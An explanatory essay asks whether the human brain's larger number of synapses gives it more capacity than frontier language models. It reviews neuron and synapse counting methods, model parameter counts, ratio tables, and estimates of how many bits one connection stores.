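# Does the human brain's larger number of connections give it more capacity than frontier language models?

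## The argument from size and the terms it uses

The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, linked by 100 trillion or more connections. A large language model computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models of 2026 have between one trillion and about ten trillion of them. Researchers often treat each parameter as the counterpart of one connection in the brain. By that count, the brain is tens to hundreds of times larger than a leading language model.

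The models nevertheless recall far more facts than any one person. A single model can answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry and the rivers of Mongolia, in dozens of languages. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a 2025 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks how both observations can be true. It reports three chatbots' estimates that a typical adult knows a few million facts and a leading model a few billion. These figures are guesswork, as the essay acknowledges, because there is no agreed way to count facts, but it is much less doubtful that the models know more. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay about the same puzzle, says that no living person would come close to a language model across the wide range of questions researchers use to test one.

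### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, mostly on branches called dendrites, and sends its own signals along a fibre called the axon. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes the usual sequence: a burst of electricity runs down the axon, the axon's endings release chemicals, and the dendrites of the next neurons catch them. A *synapse* is the junction where this happens, or more generally any junction through which one neuron influences another. A synapse's strength is the size of its effect on the receiving cell. Some synapses make that cell less likely to fire.

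The strength of a synapse can change with experience. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it, and neuroscientists now think that much of learning consists of such changes.

An artificial neural network copies this scheme in a very simplified form. Its *units*, or artificial neurons, are steps in a calculation, with no physical existence of their own. A unit takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

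output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the offset b are *parameters*, the numbers in an artificial network that training adjusts. People in the field use "weight" to mean nearly the same thing as "parameter".

In an interview with the podcast *StarTalk*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explained how such a unit can detect an edge. For example, a unit might take input from six pixels of an image, three in one column and three in the column to its right. Each left-hand pixel has a weight of +1 and each right-hand pixel a weight of −1. If both columns are equally bright, the weighted sum is zero and the unit does not respond. If each left pixel has brightness 0.9 and each right pixel 0.1, the sum is 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4 and the unit responds strongly. With these six weights, it detects edges that are brighter on the left. Later units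 can combine edges to detect beaks and eyes, and units after those can combine beaks and eyes to detect birds.

Artificial neurons only loosely resemble biological ones. Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that they are caricatures of biological neurons, which vary the timing and strength of their signals and differ greatly from one another. Comparing the number of synapses with the number of parameters is also complicated because a synapse sits in one place, whereas a language model applies the same parameters to every piece of text it processes.

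### Tokens and training

Those pieces, called *tokens*, are whole words or parts of words, and are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For example, a model might process "unhelpfully" as "un", "help" and "fully".

Training sets the parameters by making the model predict tokens. Engineers start with random values and feed in text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates the error, or *loss*, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text is "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" and the model gives "Ulaanbaatar" (treated here as one token) a probability of 1%, the loss for that token is about 4.6. At 90%, it would be about 0.1.

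The program then has to find out, for each parameter, whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the loss. One could nudge a single parameter, see what happens and move on to the next, but Hinton points out that with a billion of them, each needing many changes, this would take practically forever. A method called *backpropagation* uses calculus to pass the error backwards through the network and work out the effect of every parameter at once. Each one then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

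w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over trillions of tokens. The parameters come to encode facts such as the capital of Mongolia because doing so improves the predictions, without anyone entering those facts into the model.

In the same interview Hinton stresses that a network picks up regularities and applies them to new cases, which language models do. His claim that a network does not literally remember its training data is too strong for them, because they also memorize. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says they routinely memorize whole pages after a single exposure. Much less is clear about the brain. Hinton says nobody knows how it gets the information about which synapses to strengthen and which to weaken.

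### Capacity and sample efficiency

The word "capacity" can mean at least three things in this debate:

- *Storage capacity* is how many bits of learned information a system can hold and later use.
- *Expressivity* is the range of input-output functions that a unit or network can compute, given the right settings.
- *Competence* is what the system can in fact do with the settings it has.

A lookup table and a program for long multiplication can both multiply whole numbers of up to six digits. The table lists the product of every pair. There are a million times a million pairs and each product needs about 40 bits, so the table fills 40 trillion bits, or five terabytes. The program fits in a few hundred bytes. The two are equally competent on numbers of up to six digits, but only the program also works on seven-digit numbers. The table's memory still has far more storage capacity, because someone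 could wipe it and fill it with five terabytes of other data. The table is also more expressive, because with other entries it could return any 40-bit answer to any pair, whereas the program can only multiply.

Expressivity also depends on more than storage, because a network with fewer bits can compute a function that one with more bits cannot. Consider a unit that fires when the weighted sum of two on-off inputs exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights makes it fire only when exactly one input is on, because any weights that let each input trigger it alone also let both trigger it together. Three such units can do this if an "either" unit fires when at least one input is on, a "both" unit fires when both are, and an output unit fires when "either" is active and "both" is not. Each unit has two weights and a threshold, so the network has nine numbers. Each number can be 1, −1, 0.5 or 1.5,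 so 18 bits describe them all. A single unit cannot do this even if each of its three numbers takes up 64 bits.

Competence also depends on training. A language model with random parameters has the same storage capacity and expressivity as it does after training, but it produces gibberish. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* says the brain has about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4. It also casts doubt on the idea that competence is purely a matter of size, because a bee manages complex tasks with around 100,000 neurons.

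*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Two learners can differ in sample efficiency and end up equally capable, as when one person needs 20 hours of practice to drive as well as another does after 200. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, by which a person who learns to drive in 20 hours far surpasses existing self-driving systems.

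Such comparisons depend on how much earlier learning they count. A teenager has spent some sixteen years seeing and moving before the first driving lesson. At an October 2023 panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a brain research centre at MIT, Hinton complained that earlier comparisons had set an MIT undergraduate against a network that started from nothing. He said the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate and an already trained language model are given a new task.

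### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument from size runs:

1. A synapse is like a parameter: each is an adjustable connection strength, and a network keeps what it has learned in those strengths.
2. A network with more of them has more capacity.
3. The brain has far more synapses than any language model has parameters.
4. So the brain has more capacity than any language model.

The idea that networks store information in the strengths of their connections came to AI from neuroscience, and The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls it a foundational tenet of that field. People draw different conclusions from the number of connections depending on what they mean by capacity. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* infers that the brain can store far more information than any current artificial network. Wright, Wang and colleagues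 (2026) instead draw a conclusion about competence in *Physical Foundation Models*, a proposal for new computer hardware. In what they call the biology counting argument, they note that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that its neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial units, so they think human-level intelligence may require models with 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They consider this a reasonable hypothesis but say they do not know whether future AI will need such sizes. Their inference is weaker than the one about storage, because a count of synapses cannot by itself determine how many parameters a given ability requires. For example, a program of a few hundred bytes can give the same answers as a five-terabyte lookup table.

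Counting one parameter per synapse may understate or overstate the brain's size, and an exchange in the comments under the LessWrong essay includes an argument for each. The essay's author thought that one synapse might need several numbers to describe it, such as its strength, its recovery time and its sensitivity to different chemicals. The pattern of connections would hold further information, and a language model has little of that because its layout is so regular. A commenter replied that the brain's effective number of parameters is probably below 100 trillion, because the brain cannot run a global learning algorithm and many synapses may therefore stay close to their random starting values. The author answered that a language model's parameters start out random too. Neither offered measurements. If the true figure were ten times lower than 100 trillion, the brain would be slightly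 larger than the biggest models, and if it were ten times higher, the brain would be thousands of times larger than the smaller ones.

The claim that more parameters bring more capacity is fairly safe for storage, provided each connection holds about as much in one network as in the other. The main evidence that more parameters also bring more competence comes from language models. Hinton told *StarTalk* that over several years these models improved predictably each time companies made them bigger and gave them more data. But those models were all of one family, and their data grew along with their size. A brain differs from a language model in its wiring, its way of learning and its data.

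### Why the larger network might recall less

If the brain does have the greater storage capacity, we still need to explain why it holds fewer facts than the models do. The proposed explanations are compatible with one another.

Perhaps most of the brain's connections serve abilities that tests of facts don't measure, such as recognizing faces, planning tomorrow, brushing a spider off a shoulder and keeping a steady body temperature. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests a variant, in which models learn facts in a shallower and more compact form that limits how creatively they can use them. A person would then use more connections for each fact but could do more with it. But the number of connections left to explain is very large. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, had about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and some neuroscience results suggest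 that each synapse is equivalent to many parameters. Counting synapses that way, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* asks what the more than 99,999 things are that GPT-3 lacks and that would each need a whole GPT-3. Even if a synapse is equivalent to only one parameter, there would have to be about a thousand such things. Vision and movement are surely among them, but it isn't obvious that they account for them all.

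Another possibility is that the brain uses its connections less efficiently than language models do. Hinton gave the best-known version of this view in May 2023. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports that Hinton told MIT Technology Review that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. He suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people have. Digital Scholarship quotes an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley in which Hinton drew the same inference.

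That was his view in 2023, but the reasoning has a gap. GPT-4 was also trained on vastly more text than any person reads, so its store of facts could come from its data and be weak evidence about its learning algorithm. Like brains, language models have many spare connections, since engineers can shrink a model like GPT-3 by orders of magnitude.

By 2026 Hinton was emphasizing the ratio of connections to experience rather than size. A life lasts two or three billion seconds, he told *StarTalk*, so a person has far more connections than experiences (over 30,000 synapses for every second of life, on his figures). A language model has about one percent as many connections and thousands of times more experience. Backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections, but a person has to learn as much as possible from each experience. Hinton takes this as a reason to think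 that the brain may not use backpropagation.

On this reading, the extra synapses improve sample efficiency, or how much the brain learns from each example. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* develops this idea into an openly speculative proposal. It suggests that the brain is heavily *overparameterized*, meaning it has far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and that the right kind of training would lead such a network to general rules while it retained few details. That would explain why people remember poorly but generalize well. In support, the essay points out that larger language models already improve more per token of training data than smaller ones.

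Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies brain-like learning, finds the argument from size coherent but rejects it. In a comment on the essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, he objects that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Dwarkesh Podcast objects that, according to a standard formula for how a language model's error depends on its size and its data, even an infinite number of parameters would cut the data it needs only about tenfold, whereas people need at least thousands of times less data than the models do. Because researchers fitted that formula to language models, it gives good reason to doubt that enlarging today's models would make them learn as people do, but much weaker reason to doubt that extra synapses help a brain that learns in some other way.

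## Anatomical counts and published model sizes

The ratio of synapses in a human brain to parameters in a language model depends on an estimate and an exact count. A company that trains a model knows how many parameters it has, even if it doesn't publish the number. Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, or even all the neurons, so anatomists count small samples and extrapolate.

### Counting neurons

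Stereology, the older of the two main methods, estimates the number of cells in a solid object from thin slices of it. Counting every cell visible in each slice would overcount large cells, because they appear in more slices than small ones. Stereologists instead compare two planes a known distance apart and count only the cells that come into view between them, so they count each cell once whatever its size or shape. This gives the density of cells. They estimate the tissue's volume by laying a grid of points over evenly spaced slices and counting the points that land on tissue, then multiply density by volume to get the total. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports that the frontal lobes of Danish men have 213 cubic centimetres of cortex with 36.7 million neurons per cubic centimetre, for a total of 7.8 billion.

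Pakkenberg and a colleague had earlier used this method to count neurons in the neocortex of 94 Danish adults. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human cerebral cortex. Men averaged about 23 billion neurons there and women about 19 billion, but individuals ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion, so two people without brain disease can differ by a factor of two.

Stereology is hard to apply to a whole human brain, which is large and has neurons packed very unevenly. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, avoided the problem of unevenness with the isotropic fractionator, a method that destroys the tissue's structure. They cut each brain into cortex, cerebellum and the rest, and ground the pieces in a detergent solution that breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one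 nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. They shook the liquid until the nuclei had spread evenly, added a dye that makes DNA glow, counted the nuclei in a tiny known volume under a microscope and scaled up to the full volume. To distinguish neurons from other cells, they added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked what share of at least 500 nuclei it had marked. The process took four to six weeks per brain.

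The four male brains in the study had an average of 86.1 billion neurons and about as many other cells. The cerebral cortex made up 82 percent of the brain's mass but held only 16.3 billion neurons. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, held 69.0 billion, or 80 percent of the total, in a tenth of the mass. The rest of the brain held less than a billion. The antibody misses a few kinds of neuron, including the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, but this hardly affects the total. Walløe and colleagues estimated that there are 28 million Purkinje cells, less than 0.05 percent of the cerebellum's neurons.

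The result replaced a round figure of 100 billion that had no known origin. In 2007, Herculano-Houzel and a colleague informally surveyed senior neuroscientists. Most believed the number was already known, but none could name the original source (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

The new figure has problems too. The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked backwards from the published mean, spread and range to recover the four individual counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With only four brains and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average man is

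86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion.

The factor of 3.18 is large because four values give a poor estimate of how much people vary. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which ends where the first interval begins.

Goriely could not explain the difference. The women's brains were lighter, 1,291 grams on average against 1,509, and scaling their count up in proportion would give 78.6 billion. But among the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest. The gap could also come from age, or from errors that neither laboratory noticed. He concludes that we do not know how many neurons the human brain has. Lent (2025) replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defending the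 figure but recommending caution in using it. Lent was an author of the 2009 study, and his group also counted the women's brains. Nine brains are too few to support the certainty of his title, but Goriely argues only that 86 billion is unproven, and the data do not rule it out.

Larger samples have not settled how many neurons the cortex has. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists four studies. Two used stereology, on 111 and 94 brains, and found averages of 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. The isotropic fractionator gave 16.3 billion in four brains in 2009, but only 10.2 billion when another group applied it to 43 brains in 2023. For the cerebellum, stereology gives 109 billion of the small neurons called granule cells, while the fractionator gives 69 billion neurons of all kinds. Using stereology's counts for both regions, the brain has over 120 billion neurons.

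This matters less for the comparison with language models than it might seem, because the best estimates of the number of synapses aren't based on the number of neurons.

### Counting synapses

Synapses are so small that anatomists count them with electron microscopes. *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020) reports that excitatory synapses in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, have an average contact area of 0.047 square micrometres, equal to a disc about a quarter of a micrometre across. As with neurons, anatomists find the density of synapses in small samples and multiply it by the volume of the region.

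*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) is the source of the standard human figure. Researchers sampled each of the four main regions of the neocortex in the brains of five young men and counted synapses under the electron microscope. The average total was 164 trillion, with a standard deviation of 17 percent. To check whether synapses disappear between death and the preservation of the tissue, they kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days under conditions like those of a human corpse. Synapse density fell by 3.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Even with eight blocks of tissue per brain, about two-thirds of the variance among the human brains could come from measurement error rather than real differences between people.

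Two years later, *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), by Pakkenberg and colleagues, gave a rounded total of 0.15 quadrillion synapses, or 1.5 × 10¹⁴. Most later writers cite this number. A 2005 article by D. Drachman, quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, gives 20 billion neocortical neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in total. This isn't independent evidence, because Drachman cites Pakkenberg's group for these figures. He also gives a density of a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre. The Danish men's neocortex had a volume of about 514 cubic centimetres, so that density would mean over 500 trillion synapses, more than three times his own total.

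Newer instruments allow a more direct count within a small block of tissue. Santuy and colleagues used an ion beam to shave 20 nanometres at a time off the face of each block, and photographed each fresh surface. The photographs stack into a three-dimensional image in which one can follow and count every synapse. The drawback is that the method covers very little tissue. Their twelve blocks of mouse hippocampus totalled about six millionths of a cubic millimetre.

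Electron microscope studies of human cortex suggest a higher synapse density than stereology does. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) uses a constant density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre across the cortex in its computer simulation. At that density, 514 cubic centimetres would contain about 340 trillion synapses.

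In the largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024), a team from Harvard and Google, found 150 million synapses. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that the sample is half the size of a grain of rice and that its data fill 1.4 petabytes. The sample contains some 16,000 neurons, or about 9,400 synapses per neuron. At the same density, the whole neocortex would hold about 77 trillion synapses.

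The low and high densities differ by a factor of more than four, with the stereological estimate between them. None of the three is clearly the best. The Harvard and Google sample is by far the largest, but it comes from one place in one brain, and its density would be too low if the software missed some synapses. The density in the simulation comes from much less tissue, but researchers could follow each synapse in it through the stack. A complete count would settle the question, but at 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, imaging all of one man's neocortex would produce about 700 exabytes of data. Researchers have so far completed such a count for a fruit fly, whose brain has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*.

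Synapse counts from mice can't substitute for human counts. Researchers from the laboratories of David Freedman at the University of Chicago and Narayanan Kasthuri at Argonne National Laboratory compared matching neurons in the primary visual cortex of adult primates and mice. The primate neurons had two to five times fewer synapses, according to UChicago News. Multiplying the number of human neurons by the number of synapses on a mouse neuron could therefore greatly overestimate the human total. The result covers only one layer of one area, though, and neurons in the human sample from Harvard and Google still have thousands of synapses each.

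### From the neocortex to the whole brain

These estimates cover only the neocortex, while popular writing usually gives a figure for the whole brain. Scientific American gives "some 100 trillion" synapses, and Aberlin's *Special Delivery* gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Much of this tenfold difference comes from a multiplication error.

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* traces a 2015 Wikipedia estimate of 700 trillion synapses in the brain to a calculation that multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each. But the 7,000 is Drachman's figure for the neocortex, and most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have only a handful of synapses each.

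The cerebellum shows how much difference this makes. If each of its 69 billion neurons had 7,000 synapses, it would have about 480 trillion, three times the neocortex's 150 trillion. But if "a handful" means five, the granule cells receive only about 0.35 trillion. The 28 million Purkinje cells receive up to 200,000 each, or at most 5.6 trillion in total. The cerebellum's other types of neuron are much less numerous than the granule cells. By this rough sum, the cerebellum adds perhaps 4 percent to the neocortex's total. The rest of the brain below the cortex has under a billion neurons by the 2009 count, and even 10,000 synapses on each would add only 7 trillion.

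AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used volume and energy use as two other proxies for the number of synapses. The neocortex makes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume and uses about 44 percent of its energy. If synapses are proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if they are proportional to energy use, about 2.3 times as many. Starting from 140 trillion in the neocortex, this gives 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. Neither proxy is very good. The 80 percent includes white matter, the bundles of long axons under the cortical surface, where synapses are scarce, and energy use also depends on how often neurons fire. In mice, Santuy and colleagues found the highest densities of synapses in the cortex and hippocampus and low ones in the cerebellum and brainstem, which suggests that the multiplier is closer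 to 1.3 than to 2.3.

Young children have more synapses than adults, but too few to support the figure of 10¹⁵ that some sources give for three-year-olds. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, published in 1979, puts peak density at one to two years of age, about 50 percent above the adult average. Applying that increase to the adult count of 150 trillion gives at most 225 trillion, because a toddler's cortex is smaller than an adult's.

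Estimates for the adult brain range from about 100 trillion connections, using the lowest density and the smaller multiplier, to nearly 800 trillion, using the highest density and the larger multiplier. A total close to 10¹⁵ is therefore possible, but only with the highest values at both steps. A total between 150 and 350 trillion is more likely.

### Parameters, total and active

Model sizes can be hard to establish because some companies keep them secret, but those that release a model's weights for anyone to download also reveal how many parameters it has. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

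Most of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token because they have a *mixture-of-experts* design. An ordinary network uses every parameter for each token, so GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters. In a mixture of experts, many of the model's layers contain several sub-networks, called experts. A small routing network scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. If a layer has 16 experts of equal size and the router picks two, each token uses an eighth of the layer's expert weights.

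A model's *active parameters* are the ones it uses to process any one token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 49 billion active parameters, or 3 percent of its total. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The router chooses different experts for different tokens, so processing a page of text can use far more of the model than processing a single token.

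The total parameter count is the right figure for storage capacity, since an expert that isn't used for one token still holds what it learned in training. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The neocortex's 150 trillion synapses are 94 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's total parameters and about 3,000 times its active parameters. Using the second ratio to compare memory makes the model look about 30 times smaller than it is.

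OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so every number for those is an outside estimate. These estimates vary widely even for old models. The previous section quoted Hinton's range of 500 billion to a trillion for GPT-4, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 1.8 trillion in 2023. The upper end of the range for 2026, about ten trillion, is also an outside estimate and could be wrong by a similar factor.

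### The ratios

The table divides four estimates of the number of synapses by three model sizes. The smallest is DeepSeek V4 Pro's, the middle case is 2.8 trillion, and the largest is the outside estimate for closed models.

| Synapses | 1.6 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion (low figure for the whole brain) | 63 | 36 | 10 |
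| 150 trillion (neocortex, by stereology) | 94 | 54 | 15 |
| 320 trillion (AI Impacts' upper figure for the whole brain) | 200 | 114 | 32 |
| 1,000 trillion (highest popular figure) | 625 | 357 | 100 |

For example, 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses divided by 2.8 × 10¹² parameters is about 54. The brain has more synapses than the model has parameters in every cell of the table, and no plausible error in the anatomy would reverse that for these models. A model would need about a hundred trillion parameters to match even the lowest synapse count. The ratio is much less certain and could be 10 or several hundred. Uncertainty about the brain contributes more to that range than uncertainty about the models. The bottom row deserves less weight than the others because of how the figure of 10¹⁵ is usually derived.

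It is debatable whether to count the whole brain, since much of it has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The cerebellum's role in memory and language is disputed, but it has so few synapses per neuron that including it barely changes the result. The ratios also compare only numbers of connections and don't account for how many bits each one stores.

The reuse of weights also complicates the comparison. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about a word at the start is available at the end. The brain, however, has no known way to copy a synapse's strength to another part of the cortex.

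An artificial network can look for edges at a million positions in an image by applying the six weights of the previous section's edge detector at each one. A network that cannot reuse its weights, such as the visual system, needs a separate detector at each position, or six million connections in total. If all the detectors do the same job, most of those connections add nothing to what the network can recognize. A count of synapses would then overstate how many parameters a model needs to do the same thing.

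However, it would not exaggerate the brain's storage capacity. Six million separate connections can hold far more information than six, even if experience happens to give every detector the same connection strengths. The strengths can also differ, since each detector can adapt to its own part of the visual field. No one knows how many of the brain's synapses are near-duplicates in this sense.

The difference is smaller for language than for vision. A listener hears words one after another, and largely the same circuits process each one, so the brain also reuses its synapses from word to word. The duplicates should therefore be concentrated in the parts of the cortex that process many locations at once, especially those for sight and touch.

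## Measurements of how much one connection stores

Counting connections shows which system has the larger memory only if a synapse and a parameter hold similar amounts of information. If a synapse held a hundredth of a bit and a parameter held ten bits, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would store more than the 150 trillion synapses of the neocortex. Researchers have estimated both amounts, using different methods. For synapses, they measured sizes under an electron microscope and worked out how many different sizes there are. For parameters, they trained language models on data whose information content they knew and tested how much of it the models could reproduce.

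### Limits from theory

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each connection can take S distinguishable strengths, then n connections can hold at most

n × log₂ S bits.

Three connections with four possible strengths each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible settings, so they can record which of 64 things happened, or 6 bits. The limit from counting settings applies to every method of learning, but it assumes that the network stores everything it has learned in the strengths. If the choice of which neurons to connect also carries information, the network can store more.

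By the same bound, a parameter count means little without the parameters' precision. Kajitsuka and Sato's *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can memorize N facts with roughly √N parameters, so about a thousand parameters could hold a million random yes-or-no facts. Those facts contain a million bits, so each parameter would need about a thousand bits of precision. Engineers usually store a language model's parameters in 16 bits each or fewer.

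The bound does not tell us whether a network can make use of all its settings. In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, solved this for the simplest case: a single unit that fires when the weighted sum of its N inputs is above zero. Suppose there are P random input patterns, and a coin toss decides for each one whether the unit should fire. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) gives Cover's formula for the probability that some choice of weights gets all P answers right:

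p = 2^(1−P) × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two inputs and four patterns, p is (1 + 3)/8, or one half. In general, p is one half whenever P = 2N, and for large N it drops from almost 1 to almost 0 as P passes 2N. A unit with 1,000 inputs can nearly always learn 1,800 random associations, but its chance of learning 2,200 is about one in 100,000. Each association has a random binary output, which is one bit, so the unit stores about 2 bits per weight.

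*Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) describes how the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in 1988. She treated every possible set of weights as a point on a sphere and calculated what fraction of the points give the correct answer for every pattern. Each new association shrinks that fraction, and at 2N associations it reaches zero. Her method can also require the weighted sum to differ from zero by a minimum margin, so that a little noise doesn't change the answer. The unit can store fewer associations when the margin is larger.

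Cover's and Gardner's results assume random, unrelated patterns and weights that can take any value. In real experience, many patterns are related. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review, reports that a unit can store more patterns when they are correlated. But *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* shows that the number can fall below 2N if similar patterns need different answers, as when an edible mushroom looks almost like a poisonous one.

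The assumption that weights have unlimited precision matters more for the comparison with brains, because even then each weight stores only about 2 bits. A synapse with many distinguishable strengths might therefore store far fewer bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of strengths.

### Pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus

Most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrite. A spine with a larger head generally has a stronger synapse, so anatomists can estimate a synapse's strength from a picture of its spine. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used this method to find out how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

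The ideal experiment would give two synapses the same history of signals and compare their sizes. Two synapses naturally share that history when one axon forms both of them on the same dendrite, because they receive the same incoming signals and belong to the same receiving cell. Researchers found 10 such pairs in a reconstructed block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, and added 7 pairs from two other rats.

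The two spines in a pair had nearly the same head volume. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean) was 0.083, so the volumes typically differed by about 12 percent. By comparison, the largest spine heads in the data were 60 times the size of the smallest. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39 and the two spines were no more alike than spines picked at random, so shared signals on the axon's side alone did not produce the match.

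The next step was to work out how many sizes fit between the smallest and the largest if each has a spread of 0.083. The team spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right one 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. At that spacing each size is about 17 percent larger than the one before, so the number of sizes is

ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26,

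and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits. At a stricter threshold of 76 percent, there are 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

The figure of 4.7 bits is not corrected for the mistakes of an observer who is right only 69 percent of the time. The standard correction from information theory starts with the range from smallest to largest, which covers about 49 standard deviations (ln 60 divided by 0.083). Subtracting about 2 bits for noise with a bell-shaped distribution leaves log₂ 49 − 2, or roughly 3.6 bits per synapse.

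Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, used another method on the same block of tissue. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and put the smallest in a bin with every head that differed from it by less than the typical difference within a pair. They repeated this with the remaining heads until they had 24 bins. If the bins were equally full, a synapse's bin would carry log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Because some bins held more spines than others, it carried 4.1 bits.

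The 2024 method is less sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from an older study would raise the 2015 method's count of sizes from 26 to 39, but the 2024 method's count only from 24 to 25. The agreement between the two results is weak confirmation, since they come from the same tissue and several of the same researchers. The 2024 paper used only the 10 pairs in the main block and got a higher coefficient of variation, 0.12, which would give 19 sizes and 4.2 bits in the 2015 formula.

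The result is less fragile than such a small sample suggests, because the number of bits is a logarithm and halving the number of sizes removes only one bit. In a 2022 preprint, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues from the same group report that the capacity differs between parts of the hippocampus and changes after strong stimulation (*Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*). Applying one figure from young adult rats to the whole human neocortex is therefore a guess.

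### From distinguishable sizes to stored memories

A synapse's size can be precise without the brain being able to read it precisely. When a signal arrives, a synapse often releases no chemical at all. If the chance of release is p, the number of signals it takes to average this noise down to a coefficient of variation of 0.083 is

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²).

For p = 0.1, this gives about 1,300 signals, which take 22 minutes at one per second. For p = 0.5, 145 signals are enough. Bartol and colleagues conclude that a synapse must average its activity over minutes to set its size so accurately, and they note that its strength cannot be read from a single signal. A neuron adds up the signals from thousands of synapses at once, which averages out some of the noise in the sum but does not reveal the strength of each synapse.

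A synapse's size can be precise without recording anything learned. The matched pairs show that factors shared by the two synapses control their size. Experience is one of these factors, but others could be chemical conditions in the dendrite or random events in the cell's past. A synapse could also have stored something last month that has since been overwritten.

Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses can also count the same information twice. If both synapses in a pair always reach the same size, the second adds no information, so the pair holds 4.7 bits, not 9.4. In the rat tissue, only 20 of the 287 measured spines belonged to such pairs, so this correction would be small. It could matter more in parts of the cortex, where one cell may contact another through four to eight synapses.

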